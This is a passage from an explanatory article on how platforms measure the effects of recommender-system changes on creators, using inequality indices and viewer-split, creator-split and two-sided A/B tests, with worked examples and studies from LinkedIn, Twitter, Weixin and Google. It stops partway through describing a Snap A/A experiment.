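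The *top-1% share* is the percentage of all views that goes to the top 1% of creators. With 100 creators, the top 1% is one large creator, whose share rises from 8.0% to 8.2%. The measure is easy to understand, but it ignores how the remaining views are divided. Views could move from the smallest creators to mid-sized ones without changing it.

The *Atkinson index* includes a parameter, ε, for how much the person using it dislikes inequality. If v is a creator's number of views,

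Atkinson index = 1 − [average of v^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / (average of v).

With ε = 1 this formula would divide by zero, so the definition uses the geometric mean instead:

Atkinson index = 1 − (geometric mean of v) / (average of v).

The geometric mean of 100 numbers is the hundredth root of their product. In the example, it falls from 318 to 290 while the ordinary average rises from 1,000 to 1,010. The index therefore rises from 0.68 (1 − 318/1,000) to 0.71 (1 − 290/1,010).

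| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total views | 100,000 | 101,000 |
| Average per creator | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Median | 222 | 200 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Top-1% share | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Atkinson index (ε = 1) | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Of the three measures, only the Atkinson index specifies how to trade inequality against the total. Someone with ε = 1 thinks a given percentage change matters equally for every creator, whatever their size. For them, the original 100,000 views are as good as 318 views for each creator, and the new 101,000 views are as good as 290 each, so the launch is a loss of about 9%. Someone with ε = 0 cares only about the total and would approve the launch. The larger total and the greater inequality balance at an ε of about 0.11, so even a fairly mild dislike of inequality is enough to reject this launch.

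With ε = 1, however, the index reaches its maximum of 1 if even one creator has no views, because the geometric mean is then zero. Many creators on a real platform have no views, so a smaller ε is more practical. All three measures can also mislead when creators leave. If the ninety small creators left and the company calculated the Gini coefficient for the remaining ten, it would be 0, which means perfect equality.

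### LinkedIn's use of the Atkinson index

Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Experimentation*, describe a LinkedIn system that calculated the Atkinson index for every experiment the company had run over the previous year, several thousand in all. For each metric, such as visits or job applications, the system calculates the index separately for members in the treatment and control arms. The difference is the experiment's effect on inequality, which the system tests for statistical significance.

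The company chooses ε by asking decision-makers how many sessions they would give up to spread them more evenly among users. They imagine running a site that is heading for a million sessions a week, where half of the users account for 95% of the sessions. Engineers could reduce that share to 70%, but the total would fall. The smallest total a decision-maker would accept determines their ε. Someone who would accept 900,000 sessions has an ε of about 0.2, and someone who would accept about 476,000 has an ε of 1.

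Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest treating a 0.01 rise in the index as equivalent to losing 1% of sessions. Under their formula, in which value equals total × (1 − Atkinson index), this is accurate only if inequality is low to begin with, and views are usually spread very unequally among creators. In the 100-creator example, the index rises by 0.03, which their rule would treat as a 3% loss, but the increase in inequality alone reduces the value by nearly 10%.

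The system also estimates the effect on the whole site, because an experiment can reduce inequality among its participants while increasing it overall. Suppose a site has ten members, of whom eight visit once a month, one visits five times and one visits ten times. A feature given to the two most active members raises the visits of one from five to nine and leaves the other at ten. The Gini coefficient for those two falls from 0.17 to 0.03, but for all ten members it rises from 0.47 to 0.51.

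Every month, a team at LinkedIn picks the experiments that most increased or decreased inequality and asks the people who ran them what they had intended. If inequality fell, the team encourages them to continue in the same direction. If it rose, the team usually recommends finding out which groups of members the change affected differently. Many of the effects, good or bad, were unintended.

One experiment notified job seekers about suitable new jobs within minutes. Applications rose, and inequality in members' engagement fell. Engagement rose more among members with weak professional networks (6.72%) than among those with strong ones (2.66%). These percentages are not the real effects, because LinkedIn multiplied them by a random number for confidentiality. If it used the same number for both, the effect on members with weak networks was about two and a half times as large. Saint-Jacques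 and colleagues explain that these members had been less likely to hear about jobs through people they knew. Applications also spread more evenly across job postings, which is closer to an effect on creators because employers supply the postings.

The most important finding for launch decisions is that changes with no average effect often still affected some people. In one case, a team promoted a feature and found no average harm to other parts of the site, but inequality in engagement rose. LinkedIn eventually cancelled the change, which a launch rule based only on averages would have allowed.

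Saint-Jacques and colleagues show that averages can hide unequal effects, but they don't report how often this happened, so other companies can't take a rate from their finding. Out of 1,000 experiments with no effect on inequality, about 50 would show a significant effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Picking out the largest effects also favours lucky results, as it does with launches.

### Viewers' inequality and creators' inequality

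LinkedIn's index measures inequality among the people an experiment assigns to its arms. In a viewer-split test, those people are viewers, so the index shows how evenly visits or viewing time are spread among them. Suppose the 100,000 views in the example came from 10,000 people who each watched ten videos a day, and after the launch each person averages 10.1. Any inequality index for viewers is 0 both before and after the launch, even though ninety creators have lost a tenth of their audience.

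LinkedIn's members both read and post, which makes effects on creators harder to measure. As Nandy and colleagues explain, a member in the treatment arm gets the new feed, but the people who see that member's posts may be in either arm. The new system therefore only partly determines who sees those posts.

A company could calculate the index for creators instead, once with only the views from control viewers and once with only those from treatment viewers. If each arm contained half of the viewers, a small creator in the example would get about 111 views from the control arm and 100 from the treatment arm. The Gini coefficient would be 0.70 for control and 0.72 for treatment, so the company would see that the new model shifts views towards large creators.

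This is a useful check, but it needs large arms. If each arm had only 1% of viewers, a small creator would expect about two views from it, and roughly one in nine would get none by chance, which would make views look more unequal than they are. LinkedIn's significance test would also be invalid, because it assumes independent observations, and one creator's gain is often another's loss. Most importantly, the comparison cannot show how creators would respond to a full launch, a limit it shares with any viewer-split test.

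### Seven measures compared on Twitter

In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) measured inequality among more than 100 million people who posted tweets in August 2021, including those whose tweets got no response. They calculated seven inequality measures for impressions (a tweet being at least half visible for half a second), likes, replies and other engagement, then rated how useful each measure would be to a company.

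| Measure | What it reports | Easy to interpret | Stable | Distinguishes distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | Average difference between pairs, relative to the mean | low | high | medium |
| Atkinson index | Inequality for a chosen aversion parameter | low | high | medium |
| Top X% share | Share of engagement that goes to the top X% | high | high | high |
| Percentile ratio | For example, the 80th percentile divided by the 20th | medium | low | medium |
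| Share ratio | For example, the top 20%'s total divided by the bottom 20%'s | medium | low | medium |
| Equivalent to top X% | Percentage of authors at the bottom who together match the top X% | medium | high | low |
| Percentage of equal share | Point at which the authors below and above have equal totals | high | high | low |

The top-X% share came out best overall. The ratios did badly because at least 20% of authors got no likes, replies or retweets, so the calculation divides by zero. Lazovich and colleagues set ε to 0.5 in the Atkinson index, partly to keep it numerically stable. These ratings apply to extremely unequal data, and a platform with a large group of mid-sized creators could reasonably prefer a measure that gives them more weight.

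The Gini coefficient was above 0.95 for every kind of engagement. For comparison, *Attention Inequality in Social Media* (2016) gives values below 0.5 for income in the United States and around 0.8 for wealth. In a separate summary of the Twitter study, Lazovich (2022) reports that the top 1% of authors got almost 80% of impressions. They got about 77% of impressions on tweets from accounts the reader followed, but close to 99% for some kinds of suggestions from other accounts.

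The suggestions were more unequal, probably because many depended on the follower network. Twitter might show someone a tweet because a person they followed had liked it, so each new follower could also expose an author's tweets to that follower's own followers. This comparison shows where the inequality arose, but because it is not an experiment, it does not show what would have happened to small authors without the suggestions. Lazovich and colleagues planned to use the measures in A/B tests and left open how the choice of measure should depend on whom the test assigns to its arms.

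Later figures are hard to compare with these. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X (formerly Twitter), found an average Gini coefficient above 0.45 for posts from accounts that users did not follow. This does not mean that X had become more equal, because the audit measured exposure within the timelines of the accounts it monitored, whereas the 2021 data included millions of authors whom hardly anyone saw.

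None of these measures depends on *who* gets the views. If the ten small creators in the example swapped places with the ten large ones, all three indices would stay the same, even though ten people would have lost 97% of their audience. The same problem arises with demographic groups. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six people in which swapping two people's shares closes the gap between two groups but leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.25.

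Ghosh and colleagues then checked whether the two kinds of inequality went together, using tweets from about 175,000 American authors in 2021. On days when engagement was more unequal overall, the average gaps between groups defined by race, gender or age also tended to be larger, with correlations of up to 0.61. For combinations of these characteristics, the correlations reached 0.78. They suggest that companies without demographic data could use overall inequality as a proxy. But a correlation across days does not show that changing the ranking to reduce the Gini coefficient would also reduce the gaps between groups.

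### What EU law makes platforms disclose

Platforms have the data to calculate all these measures, but EU law does not generally require them to disclose the results. Two laws come closest to requiring this.

Regulation 2019/1150, the Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, protects businesses that reach consumers through online platforms. Article 5 requires a platform to state in its terms and conditions which main parameters determine ranking and why they matter more than others. The platform does not have to disclose its algorithm. The law clearly protects a seller on a shopping site, but it is less clear whether it covers a video maker who earns a living from advertising.

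The P2B Regulation was still in force in November 2026, but the EU is considering repealing it. The European Commission proposed the repeal in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the reason is that the newer Digital Services Act (DSA) has made much of the regulation redundant. Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the package as a proposal on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

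Repeal is complicated because the EU's Digital Markets Act relies on some of the P2B Regulation's definitions, as Göhsl (2026) explains in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*. Under the proposal, provisions that other laws refer to would stay in force until legislators amend those references, or until the end of 2032 at the latest, according to *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* by BILL, an automated legislative tracker. Even after a full repeal, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act would require platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems.

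Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks their services create, including through recommender systems. They must do this at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact. The risks include those to fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression, media pluralism and non-discrimination, and to elections, public health and minors. Article 42 requires the platforms to publish reports on their risk assessments, their countermeasures and an independent audit, though they may remove confidential information from the public versions.

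A sharp fall in the reach of small news publishers could belong in such an assessment as a risk to media pluralism. But the DSA does not name creators' lost income as a risk, and neither law requires a platform to publish how a ranking change affects creators. The company in the 100-creator example could explain that it ranks videos by predicted viewing time, publish its annual risk report and launch the new model, all without disclosing that ninety creators had lost 10% of their views.

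The large social platforms do not disclose what creators earn, so outside researchers have to look for indirect evidence. For *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025), Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato bought earnings data from Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly. Patreon does little to help people discover creators, so most creators have to find their audience elsewhere. Among those who used only YouTube for this and earned more than $10 a month on Patreon, average monthly earnings were $250 but the median was $47.

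Earnings became more concentrated between 2018 and 2024 among creators who relied on YouTube, Instagram, Twitch or Facebook, with the largest shift on Instagram. Strauss and colleagues consider recommendation algorithms a plausible cause. But the trend could also come from changes in which creators use Patreon. Earnings can also be more unequal than attention if successful creators are better at turning viewers into paying fans. Separating these explanations would require data on each creator's views, which the platforms have.

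## Why splitting only viewers, or only creators, gives wrong answers

A launch gives the new recommender to everyone, so the number a company needs is the full-launch effect:

full-launch effect = outcome if everyone has the new system − outcome if everyone has the old one.

Nobody can observe both outcomes at once, so an A/B test uses the treatment arm's average in place of the first and the control arm's average in place of the second. This works under the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* that SUTVA has two parts. One unit's outcome must not depend on which arm other units are in, and there must be no "hidden treatments", meaning differences in what units receive that their assignment does not record. A trial of a blood-pressure drug usually satisfies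 both, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another's blood pressure. A/B tests of recommenders often violate them, because creators compete for the same viewers, viewers share the same creators, and both arms' models may learn from the same data.

### A viewer-split test of a change that affects uploads

Suppose new creators on a video app get 1,000,000 views and upload 10,000 videos a day. A proposed ranking model would raise their views by 20% if every viewer had it. Uploads rise by half the percentage that views do, so a launch would raise uploads by 10%.

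The company first tests the model on 5% of viewers. These viewers would normally give the new creators 50,000 views, but with the new model they give them 60,000. This raises the new creators' total views by 1%, and they respond by uploading 0.5% more.

| | Old system | During the test | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New creators' views | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Their uploads | 10,000 | 10,050 | 11,000 |

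The 50 extra videos go into the catalogue that both arms use. Viewers in treatment and control have the same 10,050 new videos available, so the measured difference in uploads is zero, although a full launch would increase uploads by 10%.

If the model instead cut new creators' views by 20%, uploads would fall to 9,950 during the test and to 9,000 after launch, but the measured difference between the arms would again be zero. Treating half of the viewers would change total uploads by 5%, but still equally in both arms. The company could instead compare uploads before and during the test, but the smaller test's 0.5% change would be hard to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation.

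The company can, however, count views separately for each arm. In the example, new creators got 60,000 views from the treatment arm and 50,000 from a control arm of the same size. A viewer-split test can therefore show which creators lose views, as it did for cold-start videos on Kuaishou, but it cannot show how those creators respond. In *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace*, a 2021 paper from LinkedIn, Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues point out why: a creator's experience depends on the assignment of all their potential viewers. If only 5% of a creator's audience is in treatment, that audience hardly changes.

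On apps where the same people watch and post, a company can compare uploads per person between the arms and may well find a difference. That difference measures whether seeing a different feed makes people post more, for example because it gives them ideas. It leaves out the effect of gaining or losing an audience, because everyone's audience is still a mixture of both arms, as with LinkedIn's members.

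### A creator-split test that counts transfers as gains

The alternative is to split creators, instead of viewers, into treatment and control groups. Suppose 1,000 creators each get 1,000 views a day, and the test applies a new scoring formula to half of them. When a treated creator and a control creator compete for a place in a feed, the treated creator is 1.5 times as likely to win. If the formula applied to every creator, none would have this advantage, and the only effect would be a 2% rise in views because people would watch slightly more.

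| | Views per treated creator | Views per control creator |
|---|---|---|
| Old system for everyone | – | 1,000 |
| Creator-split test | 1,212 | 808 |
| New system for everyone | 1,020 | – |

The test measures an effect of +50%, while a full launch would have an effect of +2%. Most of the difference comes from views that treated creators took from control creators. The test counts each of these views twice, as a gain in one arm and a loss in the other.

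A smaller treatment arm does not help. With only ten treated creators, the control creators would lose few views, averaging about 995 each. But the treated creators would average about 1,493, still 50% more, because almost all their competitors would lack the advantage, whereas after launch all of them would have it.

### The Weixin experiment

Tencent had this problem on Weixin Channels, a large short-video platform where creators can pay for extra exposure. When a viewer reaches a promotional slot, an algorithm picks one video from several candidates. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, explain why platforms test such algorithms by splitting creators. Platforms want to measure the effects on creators, and budgets and exposure limits apply to each creator. Splitting viewers would cause its own interference, because treated viewers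 could use up a creator's budget and leave less for the control arm.

The Weixin test assigned half of the creators to a new algorithm, but their videos received 56% of the exposures. Zhan and colleagues call this gap *content exposure bias*. Comparing likes per exposure instead of total likes may remove it, but this leaves a second problem, *viewer selection bias*, because the treated videos may reach different people than the other videos do.

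For example, suppose enthusiasts like 10% of the videos shown to them and casual viewers like 2%, regardless of which videos they see. Each group sees 1,000 promoted videos. The new algorithm raises treated videos' scores only for enthusiasts, so these videos get 600 of the 1,000 exposures to enthusiasts and 500 of the 1,000 exposures to casual viewers.

| | Exposures to enthusiasts | Exposures to casual viewers | Likes | Likes per exposure |
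|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated videos | 600 | 500 | 70 | 6.4% |
| Control videos | 400 | 500 | 50 | 5.6% |

Treated videos appear to do about 15% better per exposure, but a full launch would change nothing, because each group would still see 1,000 videos and like the same share of them. If the algorithm had raised scores for casual viewers instead, the treated videos would have looked worse. When the two biases point in opposite directions, correcting only for the number of exposures can make the estimate less accurate.

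To estimate the full-launch effect from the same creator-split data, Zhan and colleagues model the competition itself. Each candidate video has a score for the viewer in question:

score = baseline + uplift (if the creator is in treatment) + random error.

Neural networks learn the baseline and the uplift for each combination of viewer and video from records of which candidate won. The video with the highest score gets the slot. With the type of random error they assume, this gives

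chance that a video wins = e^(its baseline and uplift) / sum of the same quantity for all candidates.

For example, an uplift of 0.41 multiplies the top of this fraction by 1.5. If two videos are equally suitable and only one creator is in treatment, that creator's video wins 60% of the time. If both creators are in treatment, each video wins 50% of the time, the same as if neither creator were. The model can therefore calculate what would happen if all the candidates were in treatment, even though the test rarely produces such a set.

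A second model predicts how a viewer will respond to each video, for instance the probability of a like. For every request, the full-launch effect is then

sum over candidates of [predicted response × (chance of winning if all are treated − chance if none are)],

and the estimate for the platform is the average over requests.

Neural networks make errors, and plugging their predictions directly into this formula can produce a biased result with misleading confidence intervals. The *debiased estimator* adds a correction for each request, based on how far the models' predictions were from what happened and how sensitive the final estimate is to such errors. The correction is possible because the experimenters know exactly how they randomised the creators. With it, small errors in the models have a much smaller, second-order effect on the estimate. Zhan and colleagues also fit the models on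 one part of the data and calculate the effect on another.

To check the result, they divided viewers and creators into three equal groups and let viewers see only creators from their own group. They ran the ordinary creator-split test in the first group, used the new algorithm for everyone in the second, and used the old one for everyone in the third. Comparing the second and third groups gave a benchmark without competition between treated and control creators.

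On three outcome measures, the debiased estimates from the creator-split test were close to the benchmark, while simple comparisons of treated and control videos were substantially off. One simple comparison showed a significant *positive* effect where the benchmark showed a significant *negative* one, so a company that relied on it would have launched the worse algorithm.

Zhan and colleagues measured the size of such errors by simulating 3,000 requests, with viewer responses averaging around 3. With three candidates per request, the true full-launch effect was −0.007, but the comparison per exposure gave about +0.28 on average, which has the wrong sign and is forty times as large. With eight candidates, the true effect was +0.033 and the same comparison gave about +0.92. Comparing totals was worse, with average errors of 2.3 and 4.3. The debiased estimator's average error was 0.0005 or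 less, but the simulation favoured it because the simulated competition followed the estimator's own model. The estimator's agreement with the Weixin benchmark is therefore better evidence.

The method suits the last stage of a recommender, where a few candidates compete, and is much harder to apply to retrieval from millions of items. It also treats the set of available videos as fixed. Zhan and colleagues leave long-run effects on supply for future work, so even a correct estimate of the likes creators would receive doesn't show whether they would keep making videos.

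### Merging two rankings at LinkedIn

The Weixin method corrects the estimate after a biased test. LinkedIn's engineers instead tried to build a feed in which the comparison between treated and control creators is fair from the start. This is possible only when the feed has several places to fill.

One model ranks treated creators and another ranks control creators, but the viewer sees a single list, so the two rankings must be merged. Alternating places between the two arms fails an A/A test, in which the models are identical and the merged list should match the list that either would produce. If a viewer's four best matches are all control creators, alternating moves the fourth-best down to seventh place.

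A better method is to rank *all* the candidates with both models. Each resulting list, called a counterfactual ranking, is what the viewer would see after a full launch of that model. The merged list then puts each treated creator at their position in the new model's list and each control creator at their position in the old model's list.

Sometimes a treated creator and a control creator both belong in the same place in a ranking, such as third. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ba, 2023) describes how Facebook Marketplace mostly avoided such conflicts in 2020 by putting only about 1% of sellers in each arm. Arms that small make the test much less precise. LinkedIn's 2021 method, UniCoRn (for "unifying counterfactual rankings"), allows arms of any size and settles conflicts at random. Nandy and colleagues prove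 that, when all candidates take part in the mixing, no other design has a smaller average squared distance between creators' places in the test and their places after a full launch.

LinkedIn used UniCoRn for its recommendations of people to connect with, where the recommended members take the role of creators. To keep the service fast, it chose the version that needs the least computation, in which the old model ranks everyone and the new model only reorders the treated members among the positions they already hold. One experiment changed how the system finds candidates. The old method counted the connections a candidate shared with the viewer, which favours people with large networks, and the new one divided that count by the size of the candidate's network. The treated group had 0.51% more weekly active members and 0.57% more visits than the control group.

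Only 40% of viewers saw the merged lists, so Nandy and colleagues expect these figures to understate the full effect. They had no ground truth to compare the figures with. They expected a positive result because viewers with the new system had sent more invitations in a separate viewer-split test.

Two years later, Wang and Ba, also at LinkedIn, reported that settling conflicts at random had biased these tests. Suppose that 95% of creators are in control, and that the old model ranks Xenia first while the new model ranks Yusuf first. If Xenia is in control, she has a rival for first place only when Yusuf is in treatment, which is 5% of the time. If Yusuf is in treatment, he has a rival 95% of the time. When a coin toss decides between them, Xenia loses first place in 2.5% of cases and Yusuf in 47.5%. The creator ranked first by the new model therefore gets less attention for a reason unrelated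 to the model's quality.

Wang and Ba therefore propose two principles.

- *Consistency*: if two creators have the same place in their own models' rankings, they must have the same chances of ending up in each place of the merged list, whichever arm they are in.
- *Monotonicity*: a creator whom their own model ranks higher must get at least as much attention on average as one it ranks lower.

To satisfy both, the test keeps the order of creators who are not in conflict and settles conflicts with calculated probabilities. In the example, Yusuf should win 95% of the conflicts. Each of the two creators then loses first place in 4.75% of cases. In other situations, one of the two always goes first.

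Another of their examples shows that equal arms do not solve the problem. Four videos, A to D, have values of 0.9, 1, 1 and 0.9, and viewers look only at the first two places. The old model ranks them A, B, C, D and the new one ranks them B, C, D, A.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Value after a full launch | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Test result with coin tosses | 2.15 | 1.74 |
| Test result with the consistent rule | 1.90 | 1.97 |

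With coin tosses, the worse model wins the test because video B is always ahead of C or level with it, whichever arm B is in. C should rank second when it is in treatment, and B should when it is in control, but in those cases C reaches one of the two visible places only 62.5% of the time and B 87.5%. Under the consistent rule, both figures are 75%, and the new model correctly comes out ahead, though the test still understates its advantage.

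After LinkedIn adopted the new design, a comparison showed that the earlier one had put about 85% of creators in the wrong position, typically off by two or three places. This casts doubt on the size of the effects reported in 2021, but it doesn't show that they had the wrong sign.

### When both arms learn from the same data

Even when creators don't compete with each other, a test can give wrong answers if the recommenders keep learning while it runs. Most platforms pool the clicks and views from all arms into one training set, so if data from the treatment arm shows that a new video is good, the control arm's model learns from that data too. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. In the simplest case, where the extra data helps both models equally, the test detects none of the data's benefit because both arms receive it.

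Brennan and colleagues looked for this effect in an experiment on a large recommender system with millions of users. The experiment assigned whole countries to the arms, with a quarter of them in treatment, where the recommender promoted recently published content. Control countries kept the old algorithm. Among them, engagement with recent content was higher in countries whose viewing before the test had overlapped more with that of treated countries. Treated countries showed almost no such relationship. This is what one would expect if the control model was learning from the treatment arm's discoveries. The researchers do not consider the correlation rigorous evidence of cause and effect, because countries with similar tastes may change together for other reasons.

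Training each model only on its own arm's data stops the arms from sharing data but creates a new bias. Both models train on less data than they would after launch, which may affect one model more than the other, especially if the arms differ in size. Assigning whole groups of similar viewers, such as countries, to the same arm avoids this to the extent that people in different groups watch different things, but it makes the estimates less precise.

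A company may not need the exact size of the effect if the test at least picks the better system. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) analyse when it does in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know at first. It has to balance trying uncertain options (exploration) against picking whatever has done best so far (exploitation). They find that a shared-data test picks the better algorithm if the other one does worse because it explores too much, but picks the worse algorithm if that one explores too little.

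For example, suppose 70% of viewers like one video and 50% like another. An algorithm that never explores always shows the video with the better record. If the better video happens to do badly with its first few viewers, the algorithm never shows it again. If this happens 30% of the time, an average of 64% of viewers like what they see. A second algorithm picks at random for 10% of viewers, and a third algorithm does so for 60%. Both soon learn which video is better, but their random picks continue to show some viewers the worse one.

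| Viewers who like what they see | Running alone | Sharing data with the 10% algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Never explores | 64% | 70% |
| Explores for 10% of viewers | 69% | 69% |
| Explores for 60% of viewers | 64% | 64% |

The algorithm that never explores wins the shared-data test because it learns which video is better from the other arm's data. After launch, there is no other arm to supply that data, and the algorithm's result falls to 64%. The algorithm that explores too much doesn't benefit from shared data because it already had enough, and the test correctly rejects it.

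Li and colleagues prove this pattern for several standard algorithms. When the algorithm that never explores runs alone, its losses grow in proportion to the number of viewers. When it shares data with an exploring algorithm, its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while the exploring algorithm's loss continues to grow. A longer test therefore does not correct the mistake. The proofs assume that the options' qualities never change, which is unrealistic for a catalogue with new videos every day. But new videos need new exploration, so an algorithm that never explores would gain even more from the other arm's data.

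They suggest that companies that release changes gradually track overall performance as the apparent winner receives more traffic. If performance gets worse, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm. The warning could come late, because even a small exploring arm might supply enough data for the other arm.

This bias matters for creators because exploration produces the data needed to judge a newcomer's work. Viewers in the exploring arm see the recommendations that fail, while viewers in both arms benefit from the discoveries. A company that uses shared-data tests to decide what to launch would therefore tend to explore too little, which hurts new creators and eventually viewers.

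### How the direction of bias depends on what is scarce

Whether a test overstates or understates an effect depends largely on which side of the market is in short supply. Suppose a shop runs a test with 100 shoppers in each arm, and 50% of shoppers want to buy an item under the old recommender and 60% under the new one. If the shop has 1,000 items in stock, treated shoppers buy 60 and control shoppers buy 50. The test measures a 20% lift, which is also the effect of a full launch.

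Suppose instead that the shop has only 100 items. It would sell all 100 under either system, so the full-launch effect is zero. In the test, 110 people want an item. If they all have the same chance of getting one, treated shoppers buy about 55 and control shoppers about 45. The measured lift is still 20%, because treated shoppers took items that control shoppers would have bought. A viewer-split test therefore overstates the effect on sales when stock is scarce, though it is accurate when stock is plentiful.

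A video doesn't run out, so this error is rare on video platforms, apart from cases such as Weixin's promotional budgets. Creator-split tests are the bigger problem there because viewers' time is scarce. If total viewing time is fixed, treated creators can gain viewing time only by taking it from control creators, so the test overstates the gain.

When total viewing can grow, the test may instead understate the effect. Suppose a new model makes the whole feed more enjoyable, and launching it would raise everyone's views by 10%. With half of the creators treated, people watch 5% more, but the extra views may go equally to creators in both arms, in which case the measured effect is zero. Nandy and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit. It shows every viewer a mixture of the two rankings, so it cannot detect changes in how much time people spend.

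Scarcity hardly matters for uploads in a viewer-split test. The two arms share the same creators, so the test misses how creators respond to their audience, whether that response is good or bad. Uploads would show no difference between the arms whether a launch would leave creators unaffected or eliminate a tenth of their uploads, so a flat result is not evidence of no harm. The views that new creators receive from each arm are more informative. If those views are 20% lower in the treatment arm, and the company knows from other evidence that uploads fall by half the percentage that views do, it should expect to lose about 10% of new creators' uploads after launch, even though the test shows no difference in uploads. Without such evidence, the company knows only that new creators would lose a fifth of their views, not how many would keep posting.

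## Experiments that split viewers and creators together

To learn how creators would respond to a launch, a company has to give some of them an audience that uses only the new recommender. A two-sided split does this by assigning both viewers and creators to arms and showing viewers only creators from their own arm, so each arm resembles a small platform. Google calls this design a "user-corpus co-diverted" experiment. Zhan and colleagues used a test of this kind as their benchmark on Weixin.

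### Setting up the arms

*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's procedure. The experimenters set aside x% of the catalogue for the control arm and a different x% for the treatment arm. They often keep all of a creator's videos in the same arm, because a creator with videos in both would carry the effects of one arm into the other. They then assign x% of viewers to each arm and recommend only videos from that arm's part of the catalogue to them.

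In the earlier upload example, a launch would have raised new creators' views by 20% and their uploads by 10%, but a viewer-split test found no difference in uploads. In a two-sided split with 5% of viewers and 5% of creators, each arm's viewers normally give new creators 50,000 views a day, and its creators normally upload 500 videos.

| | Control arm | Treatment arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
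| New creators' views | 50,000 | 60,000 | +20% |
| Their uploads | 500 | 550 | +10% |

Both differences now match the full-launch effect. The design also reduces symbiosis bias, because each video collects clicks from only one arm.

Using equal fractions of viewers and creators keeps the number of viewers per creator normal. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that if 5% of viewers explored the entire catalogue, the catalogue would hardly change. The opposite mismatch, 5% of viewers with 1% of creators, would give every creator in the test five times their usual audience, which alone could change how much they post. Google has not always used equal fractions. In *Online Matching* (2023), its engineers divided about ten million recent videos into ten slices and showed one slice to 6% of viewers.

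A two-sided split needs larger arms than a viewer-split test because a few videos get most of the interactions, which makes measures of the catalogue noisy. For one set of changes, Wang and colleagues therefore ran a viewer-split test on 1% of traffic for the viewer metrics and a two-sided split on 5% for the catalogue metrics.

### Reserved slots for new and little-seen videos

Su and colleagues ran their experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users. The control arm used the normal recommender, which had no explicit exploration. In the treatment arm, the recommender reserved some places in the feed for videos that were only days old or had received few positive interactions. One program retrieved videos similar to those the viewer had watched, and the usual ranking model selected from them.

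Su and colleagues measured the *discoverable corpus*, which is the number of videos that receive more than X positive interactions within a period Y after losing access to the reserved slots. A video loses access, or graduates, once it has collected a set number of positive interactions. For example, if videos graduate at 50 interactions and X is 100, a video counts only if it attracts more than 100 further interactions after its first 50, while competing with all other videos. Counting the videos' views would have proved little, since the reserved slots provide views directly.

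| Positive interactions after graduation | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The reserved slots more than doubled the number of videos with modest success and increased the number of the biggest hits by about 50%. Among videos with at least 10,000 interactions, levels of success were distributed nearly the same way in both arms, so the additional videos were not just ones that barely passed the threshold. Su and colleagues also found that the gap in the seven-day counts widened as the experiment continued because creators in the treatment arm were making more videos that went on to succeed, an effect that a viewer-split test would have missed.

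The discoverable corpus counts videos that succeed but doesn't subtract the ones they displace. Viewers have limited time, so some of the new hits' interactions probably came from established creators' videos. The count also doesn't show how many different creators had a hit. The control system had no dedicated exploration, which left a lot of room for improvement. A later two-sided split tested a subtler method, which randomly varies each video's score and varies it more when the ranking model's prediction is less certain. In that test, the seven-day counts rose by 5.33% for the lower threshold and 5.66% for the higher one.

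Wang and colleagues measured uploads as well, in a month-long test of a single reserved slot. Treated creators uploaded more than control creators, and the difference tended to grow over the month. Viewers spent 5.5% more time on videos from small creators, but total viewing time fell by 0.12%. The platform counts a gain of 0.1% as a success, so the slot would have failed a launch rule based only on viewing time.

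Kwai, a short-video platform with over 10 million creators, has used the same design. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a program that picks 200 suitable viewers for each new video. In a 21-day two-sided split, the number of people uploading on a given day rose gradually and was 2.9% higher by the end. A seven-day test would have missed much of this gain, so for their weekly tests Kwai's engineers counted how many new videos reached 1,000 or 10,000 exposures. The program's first version raised these counts by 11.7% and 8.4%. Each 1% increase in these counts corresponded to 0.13% more daily uploaders. None of the experiments reduced the number of daily viewers or their watch time.

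### Snap's test with identical systems

These results assume that a small, isolated part of a platform behaves like the whole. Researchers at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, tested this assumption directly in *The Price of Isolation* (August 2026). They ran an A/A test in which the arms differed only in their shares of viewers and creators.

- The reference arm had 10% of viewers and 70% of creators.
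- The thin-catalogue arm had 10% of viewers and 10% of creators.
- The small arm had 2% of viewers and 2% of creators.

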